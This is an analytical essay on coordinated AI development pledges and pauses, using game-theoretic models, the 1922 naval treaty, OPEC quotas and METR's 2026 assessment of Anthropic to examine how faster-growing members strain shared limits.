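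Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Plan C itself. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he argues that it is in practice the same as plain nationalist acceleration, because both call for the people who consider themselves the good side to get there first. If every side reasons this way, they will all race. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he also expects Plan C to cause mistrust among the safety-minded companies, which would have to agree on a pause at the critical moment.

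The two sides are closer than the titles suggest. In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) quotes Alexander's reply to Buterin, in which the first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and the second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. The two sides differ mainly on what to do if both options fail.

Plan C also needs a lead that may not exist. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use when the time comes. A company that stops with a three-week lead gives up little, but it also delays the frontier only slightly, because its rivals soon reach the same point.

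Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company stop its capability research, move the staff to safety and products, and resume the research if the others do not follow. In the five-developer example, a company that restrains itself fully loses 8 per period if nobody else does and gains 8 per period if everybody joins. In a race of 18 months, a one-month trial therefore loses 8 at first, then gains 8 in each of the remaining 17 months if all the others follow and keep to it. The trial is worthwhile if the chance of this is above 1 in 17, or about 6 per cent. The chance must be higher if the company cannot make up the lost month afterwards.

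This offer seems better than an unconditional stop or no stop at all. Its weakness, as Irving admits, is that the company must decide from ambiguous evidence whether others are following, and companies rarely act on such evidence. A fixed end date and a public list of what rivals must do by then would both help.

### Chinese developers and other outsiders

The commonest objection to any pledge among American companies is that Chinese developers would overtake them. Gan's model separates the follower's progress into its own research and what it picks up from the leader:

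follower's progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

With δ at about 0.11 a month, a follower six months behind gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader. If the leader stops, this contribution shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. Gan chose δ to match the AI Futures Project's estimate of about a year, so the 12-month figure does not independently confirm that estimate. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would need 4.4 months to catch up.

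The objection is right that the United States could not sustain a stop alone, but there is room for a slowdown of some months. How members slow down also matters. Gan found that if the follower kept racing, a waiting period for new models and a monthly limit on risk both lowered the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe but raised the overall chance of one. Both rules mostly take effect late, so the follower catches up at the most dangerous time. Requiring a minimum share of compute for safety research spreads the delay more evenly.

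Leakage can also happen through the market. If the members of a pledge cut their capabilities compute by 60 units and outsiders increase theirs by 15, a quarter of the cut has leaked. Customers who want the newest model may switch to an outsider, and researchers may follow them. A member that has reached its ceiling will also want to rent out its spare chips, possibly to a developer that has no ceiling. A pledge can prevent this by forbidding members to sell outsiders computing time for capability research.

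Export controls limit how much Chinese developers can expand in response to a pledge, at least while they depend on foreign chips. Open-weight models have the opposite effect, because outsiders continue to benefit from the members' work as long as members publish their best methods and models. Members could stop publishing, but they would then lose the outside checks that openness allows.

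## What happens when one member grows faster than the others

In the models so far, members mostly stayed the same size, but AI developers grow, and a division that suits every member at signing can become a bad deal for the one that grows fastest. The others then have to offer that member more, hold back its growth or let it leave.

### When the faster member leaves

The following model is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the numbers in it. Two members compete for a prize, the value of having the leading AI, which counts as 1. If they race, a member wins with probability p. If they keep to a pledge, it gets a share s of the prize, and it also gains g because the pledge makes a disaster less likely. It stays as long as

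s ≥ p − g

The two start at equal size and split everything evenly, so s is 0.5 for both. Then one grows 1.5 times as fast as the other, which makes it 1.5 times as large after one year and 2.25 times as large after two. If p follows size, the faster member's chance of winning after t years is

p = 1.5^t / (1 + 1.5^t)

With g = 0.2 it leaves once p exceeds 0.7, after about 2.1 years. With g = 0.1 the limit is 0.6, which it reaches after one year. Other growth rates give these times, in years:

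| Safety gain g | Grows 1.25 times as fast | 1.5 times | 2 times |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 6.2 | 3.4 | 2.0 |

If g is 0.5 or more, the member never leaves, because getting half the prize safely is worth at least as much as certainly winning all of it. But a modest advantage in size might greatly improve the chance of winning, since a developer's models help to build the next ones. If p followed the square of size, every time in the table would halve.

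The slower member has no reason to leave in the meantime. After 2.1 years its chance of winning a race has fallen to 0.3, so with g = 0.2 it would stay for any share above 0.1. The smallest shares the two would accept always add up to 1 − 2g, which is less than the whole prize. Some split is therefore always better for both than a race, but they still have to move from the old split to the new one.

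### Percentages and fixed amounts

A uniform percentage cap makes this adjustment by itself. Suppose A and B each own 100 units of compute and may spend 15 per cent of it on capabilities. B stays at 100 units, and A grows by half every year:

| | At signing | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A's total compute | 100 | 225 | 506 |
| A's capabilities compute at 15 per cent | 15 | 34 | 76 |
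| B's capabilities compute at 15 per cent | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 15 units as a percentage of A's compute | 15 | 6.7 | 3.0 |

Under the percentage cap, A's share of A and B's combined capabilities compute always equals its share of their combined size. In the model, s then equals p, so A has no reason to leave. But after four years A does five times as much capability research as B, and together they use 91 units instead of 30.

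If the pledge allows each member a fixed 15 units for research, they stay level in research. After four years, A has 491 units serving customers, which it could switch to research soon after leaving the pledge. Its chance of winning depends on what it could do outside the pledge, so under a fixed limit leaving becomes more attractive to A every year, even though the research gap stays at zero.

### Growth that a compute count misses

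Even equal capabilities compute does not keep two developers equally capable. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes capability as the product of training compute and what Anthropic has called compute multipliers, meaning better algorithms and model designs that get more out of each operation. Suppose A and B may each use 15 units, and A's methods improve threefold a year while B's improve twofold. After two years, A's 15 units are equivalent to 135 of the original units, and B's to 60. A has pulled ahead exactly as fast as in the model, but an auditor who counts chip-hours would see no change.

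AI that helps with research can widen the gap between members. A developer with a better internal model finds better methods sooner and uses them to build a still better model. Other members can't see this progress in the developer's compute accounts, and they may not see it in its products either, because developers use their newest models internally before releasing them.

Cotra estimates how much help AI must be giving for a developer's overall progress to double. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast if compute used to supply half of the progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplied a third. Cotra also allows for a speed-up in methods as low as two. If researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter about equally in finding methods, and compute for experiments is unchanged, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up,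 or roughly four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, which raises the figure to perhaps ten. Staff at Anthropic informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, though people are poor judges of their own productivity.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence of such growth comes from inside Anthropic, where the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees, examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

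METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This was based partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's assessment that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the previous two.

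Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, and METR offered two explanations for this. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later growth look too fast, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. METR also warned that the scores cover tasks a computer can grade, and that Anthropic's newest models are nearing the maximum score on many of them.

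METR's claim that AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration is a guess. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli's lower figure rests on compute for experiments, so it could still be right. METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. It also found that AI could not yet do the most important parts of model training on its own.

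Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. Some of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. A pledge would depend on that split more than on any figure in the assessment.

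Outsiders would probably have noticed the acceleration late. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the trend in released models alone could look like a single jump followed by progress at the old speed, and the acceleration becomes clear only once unreleased models are included. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report of August with internal data and found that the report also understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

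The assessment covers only one company, so it does not show that Anthropic is pulling away from OpenAI or Google. Amodei wrote in September that AI had begun to speed up AI development across the industry. If all the leading developers had doubled their speed, nobody's chance of winning would have changed much. A rival three months behind would still be three months behind, but that gap would represent as much progress as six months did before.

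### Why the slower member may not trust a new split

In the model, both members can always find a new split that they prefer to racing. The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states in that position may fight anyway. A rising state can promise to honour today's terms, but once it is stronger it will gain by demanding better ones, and no court can hold it to the promise. A declining state may therefore fight while its chances are still good. It may do so even if it expects no later attack, because the peace it would have to accept later could be worse for it than fighting now.

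Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power cause several kinds of war. When a shift is small or slow, the rising state can compensate its rival from what both save by not fighting. If the shift is larger than those savings, the rising state cannot make any promise that it would keep and its rival would accept.

The same calculation works for a pledge. If each developer's safety gain g is 0.2, A and B together gain 0.4 from cooperating. If B races on the first day, while the two are equal, it can expect 0.5. Suppose B instead waits until A's chance of winning a race has risen to 0.9, which takes 5.4 years. A then insists on at least 0.7 of the prize. That leaves B with 0.3 plus its safety gain of 0.2, the same 0.5 it could have expected by racing at the start. If A's chance rises above 0.9, B would have done better to race on the first day.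 A may also demand more than its minimum. B's chance in a race is by then only 0.1, so it would stay in the pledge for the safety gain of 0.2 even if A took the whole prize.

This leaves out whatever B gains from the pledge in the meantime, which could be a lot. A pledge also has an advantage over a peace treaty, because limits on research slow the shift itself. The problem is less severe for a member that is already far behind. If China's chance of winning an open race today were 0.2, it would give up much less than B by signing.

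### The naval ratios of 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty limited the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers for five powers of unequal size. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan's navy had wanted 70 per cent of the American figure but got 60 per cent. American codebreakers had read the telegrams in which Tokyo told its delegates they could accept 60. In return for Japan's agreement, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific.

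Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the ratio because he thought, probably correctly, that Japan could not afford a naval race with the United States. With a few exceptions, the powers stopped building battleships. But they had not limited the number of cruisers, so they competed in those until the London treaty of 1930 covered them too. That treaty allowed Japan about 70 per cent of the American tonnage in light cruisers and destroyers, and as many submarines as the United States, but only about 60 per cent in heavy cruisers.

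In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. At the next conference it demanded the same naval limit as the United States and Britain, and it walked out in January 1936 when they refused. By then, officers who opposed the ratios had forced many of the treaties' supporters out of the Japanese navy, and Japan had conquered Manchuria.

The model would not have predicted Japan's withdrawal. Japan's economy had grown faster than the American one since 1922, but it was still only about a fifth of the size. The treaty gave Japan three-eighths of the two countries' combined battleship tonnage, far more than it would probably have had after an open race, so by that measure the United States had more reason to leave. Japan left because its naval leaders considered a permanently inferior ratio humiliating and wanted to act freely in China, and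 some of them thought better ships and training could make up for America's greater industrial capacity. A member of an AI pledge could overestimate its chances in the same way, particularly if it keeps its best results secret.

The events that followed fit Fearon's and Powell's arguments better. In 1940 Congress approved expanding the American fleet by about 70 per cent. Japan's navy had roughly 70 per cent of the American navy's tonnage in 1941, and its planners expected this to fall to about 30 per cent by 1944. Together with the American oil embargo, that forecast was an argument for attacking at once, and Japan attacked before the ratio fell that far.

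### OPEC and the United Arab Emirates

OPEC's production quotas are a closer test of the model, because the United Arab Emirates did outgrow its share. In 2021 OPEC and its partners, including Russia, calculated each country's cuts from a baseline of its October 2018 output, which was 3.17 million barrels a day for the Emirates. The country had since spent heavily on new wells and complained that about a third of its capacity was idle. In July it blocked an extension of the cuts until the others raised its baseline.

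They settled on 3.5 million barrels from May 2022, an increase of 332,000. Saudi Arabia and Russia also got 500,000 more each, and Iraq and Kuwait 150,000 each. The Emirates therefore received only about a fifth of the total increase its complaint brought about. An AI pledge that raised one developer's limit would probably face similar requests from the rest.

In 2023, to keep the fast-growing Emirates as a member, the group gave them another 200,000 barrels for the following year. It also cut the targets of several African members that were producing less than they were allowed. These changes helped drive out Angola, a shrinking producer, which objected to its new target and left OPEC that December. In November 2025 the group agreed on a more systematic method. It would assess every member's sustainable capacity during 2026 and use the results to calculate the baselines for 2027.

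The Emirates did not wait for them and announced in April 2026 that it was leaving OPEC and the wider group from 1 May. By then it could produce about 4.85 million barrels a day, but its target was about 3.4 million. That gap was one reason for leaving, along with war in the Gulf and worsening relations with Saudi Arabia. Still, the sequence is close to the model's. Repeated target revisions kept a growing member in for almost five years, and it left when they had still not caught up with its growth.

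### Revising and indexing the shares

A scheduled revision helps only if it comes before the faster member wants to leave. In the model, the members have to reset the shares before p has moved by more than g, which means within about two years if g is 0.2 and within one year if g is 0.1. The Washington treaty provided for a conference on technical developments after eight years, and an AI pledge with the same interval would probably collapse long before its first review.

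The pledge must also settle what happens if members cannot agree on new shares. If the old shares stay in force, the slower members will refuse to change them until the faster one threatens to leave, which is how the Emirates got its first increase. If all limits lapse at a deadline, the faster member can refuse to agree and wait for it to pass. An independent panel could set the new shares by a formula, but the members would have to accept that formula in advance.

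Members could also agree on an event that triggers a revision. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra read METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. The company said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models. A trigger open to such different readings would cause disputes, and these would be hard to resolve with test scores, given METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9.

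Shares indexed to size need no meetings. The difficulty with full indexing is that the slower member ends up with less than it could have had by racing at the start, so it may never sign. A compromise is to let shares follow only half of the change in size:

s = 0.5 + (p − 0.5) / 2

With g = 0.2, the three rules compare as follows:

| Rule for shares | When the faster member wants to leave | When the slower one would have done better to race at the start |
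|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed at one half | After 2.1 years | Never |
| Fully indexed to size | Never | After 2.1 years |
| Half indexed | After 5.4 years | After 5.4 years |

Under half indexing, neither member has a grievance until the whole gain from cooperation is used up, so no promise could last longer for both of them. With g = 0.1, it lasts only 2.1 years. Half indexing is also simple enough to write into a pledge. For instance, members could calculate half of each member's limit from its compute at signing and half from its current compute.

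Any index used to set members' shares gives them a reason to inflate whatever it measures. In the 1980s OPEC considered using oil reserves to set quotas. Between 1985 and 1990 several members raised their stated reserves by around 300 billion barrels in total, with few new discoveries to match, and many analysts suspect they did it to get larger quotas. If the index measured chips, AI developers would have to buy more of them to raise their share, which is harder than changing a number, but the pledge would then encourage them to buy the chips they would need to race.

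### Limiting growth or sharing it

Instead of adjusting the shares, a pledge could limit how fast members grow. The limit would have to cover all the chips a member owns, because A's 491 units for customers showed that a limit on capabilities compute alone would not slow growth. Customers would then bear part of the burden, and a company that was growing because people liked its products could fairly complain. Limits on growth also hurt small developers most, because they need to grow to catch up.

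The London naval treaty contains a milder version. If a country not bound by its limits built ships that threatened a member, that member could exceed its own limit after notifying the others, who could then raise theirs in proportion. An AI pledge could have a similar clause for growth by outsiders. This would keep the members' limits in proportion, but each use would loosen the pledge as a whole.

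Members could also share the advantage that makes one of them grow faster. The AI Futures Project recommends limiting the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it offers to everyone else. If the leader's best model speeds up research, rivals who can rent it gain some of that speed-up. In the growth model, reducing the faster member's relative growth from 1.5 to 1.25 makes an even split last 3.8 years instead of 2.1.

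Renting the leader's model to rivals would reduce the difference in growth but not remove it, because the rivals would not get the leader's chips, unpublished methods or staff. It would also create a security risk, since thieves and outsiders who have not signed the pledge would also want a model good enough to do AI research. Sharing probably works best among companies in one country that are already subject to the same security rules.

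### Plan A's catch-up and mutual threat

The AI Futures Project's Plan A goes furthest in keeping members equal. It opens all research so that other companies can catch up, and the United States and China raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same time and rate. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a monopoly or oligopoly on AI would be terrible. Enforced parity also gives China a reason to sign, since it would otherwise expect to lose.

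Plan A's monitored industrial zones and its permits for chips and robots are also meant to prevent one country's economy from far outgrowing another's. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which the American economy grows by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to China's would be about nine times what it was at the start, or (2.5/2)^10, and the United States could crush China. At those rates, an even split would last only 3.8 years in the model with g = 0.2.

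A threat that the AI Futures Project calls mutually assured compute destruction is meant to keep a leader from breaking away. Under this arrangement, the United States places nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China places its own in Canada. The chips on each side also stop working unless the other side keeps sending them encrypted messages. A country that catches its rival cheating can destroy the rival's data centres and stop the messages.

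This makes leaving less valuable. Let q be the chance that the other side destroys the defector's compute in time, and suppose the defector then gets nothing. It stays as long as

s ≥ p × (1 − q) − g

With an even split, g = 0.2 and p = 0.9, q needs to be only about 22 per cent, so even a doubtful threat could hold back a member that was almost certain to win a race.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains why q might still be too low. The other side has to detect the violation within days, destroy the compute before the defector can defend it, and choose to do so. Forethought worries most that the other side won't choose to. If the United States cheats, China can destroy the American data centres, but it will lose its own in return. The threat must also cover chip factories and robots, since a defector could otherwise rebuild, and carrying it out would destroy most of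 both economies.

Retaliation would also leave China weaker relative to the United States. Plan A has the United States holding 35 per cent of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20 per cent. But countries keep some chips in storage, where retaliation could not destroy them. The United States has 80 per cent of these and China 8 per cent, roughly their shares of all compute before the deal. If the two countries destroyed each other's remaining chips, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. The defector might also have copied its model and its new methods to a safe place, so it would not be left with nothing.

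Forethought also objects that Plan A holds back software but lets compute grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would be about 25 times faster than without the deal. In 2040 it would be about 600 times faster, so an explosion that would have taken a year could be over in less than a day. A head start of a few days would then be decisive, and p would depend far more on who moved first than on size. Forethought leans towards limiting chips at the start and letting software improve slowly, partly because it is easier to add chips later than to persuade countries to destroy them.

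Catch-up also changes who wins if the deal fails. China would have better chips and all the published methods, and Forethought thinks China's industrial strength could then make it dominant. Anthropic takes almost the opposite position from Plan A, arguing in its paper on 2028 that the democracies' main task is to avoid squandering their lead in compute, which includes not making it easier for China to catch up.

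### Settling disputes under Plan A

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, objects that Plan A explains how each side could destroy the other's compute but not how they would settle an ordinary disagreement. In the scenario, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 how to make models that keep learning on the job. American regulators consider this too dangerous, but Chinese regulators disagree. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a joint ban.

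The critique argues that agreements exist to replace such contests of strength with a procedure, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to do. A country that has given its rival the power to damage its economy will want to know what happens before anyone uses that power. Evidence of a dangerous AI project would also be harder to judge than a missile launch on radar, because it would probably come from experts who disagree. A country whose economy depended less on chips than its rival's might also trigger the destruction to gain an advantage.

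Kokotajlo replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and still thought it had chosen well. He invited critics to propose a specific institution that would work better than bargaining by strength, and offered to adopt one that did. He argued that even without one, open research and the mutual threat would be much better than the present situation, and governments could deal with disputes case by case.

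That is a reasonable defence of Plan A against having no deal, but a much weaker answer to the commitment problem. If disputes go to whoever has more bargaining power, the terms will shift with every change in relative strength, which is what a slower member fears when it signs. A dispute procedure would not bind a superpower completely, but it could make the shifts smaller and slower. For example, the two countries could agree that the stricter rule applies for 90 days while a joint panel investigates, and that neither may use the threat during that time except against a hidden project.

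### Slowing down by the length of the lead

Amodei would keep the American lead and use part of it for safety, since he thinks democracies acting without China can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down alone. In his September essay, he claims that coordinated pacing would gain time without giving up the American lead. In his November essay, he wants to negotiate with China while keeping export controls on chips.

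A short calculation shows what the argument assumes. Let the democracies be L months ahead, and let them slow to a fraction u of their old speed while China advances at a fraction v of that speed. If v is greater than u, China catches up after L/(v − u) months. By then the slowdown has delayed the frontier by

L × (1 − u) / (v − u)

months. If v = 1, the delay is exactly L, whether the democracies stop completely or slow down only a little. With the lead of perhaps eight months that the critique of Plan A assumes, they gain eight months.

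But if China can manage only three-quarters of the old American speed, a complete stop gains almost 11 months and a slowdown to half speed gains 16. The United States can therefore gain more time than its lead if China is slower on its own, and it probably is, as Gan's model of a follower suggested. *America First* starts from this point when it asks whether the United States could pace AI alone. The need for coordination rests on the idea that China would otherwise overtake the United States, which is less likely if only one country can produce a frontier model.

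Export controls lower v, so they give the democracies more room to slow down. They also worsen China's position in an open race, which gives it a stronger reason to want a deal. Kokotajlo made the general point in his reply that the party falling behind has more reason to want a deal than the party in the lead. But a deal that kept China permanently behind would resemble the naval ratios, which Japan tolerated for only 12 years before giving notice of withdrawal.

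Each company also has a different lead over China. If the best American developer is eight months ahead and the fifth-best is three months ahead, a joint delay of five months leaves the best three months ahead and the fifth-best two months behind. The fifth-best would lose customers to Chinese models well before the United States lost its lead. If each company slowed down in proportion to its lead, this would be avoided, but the best developer would have to slow down the most, and the companies behind it would catch up.
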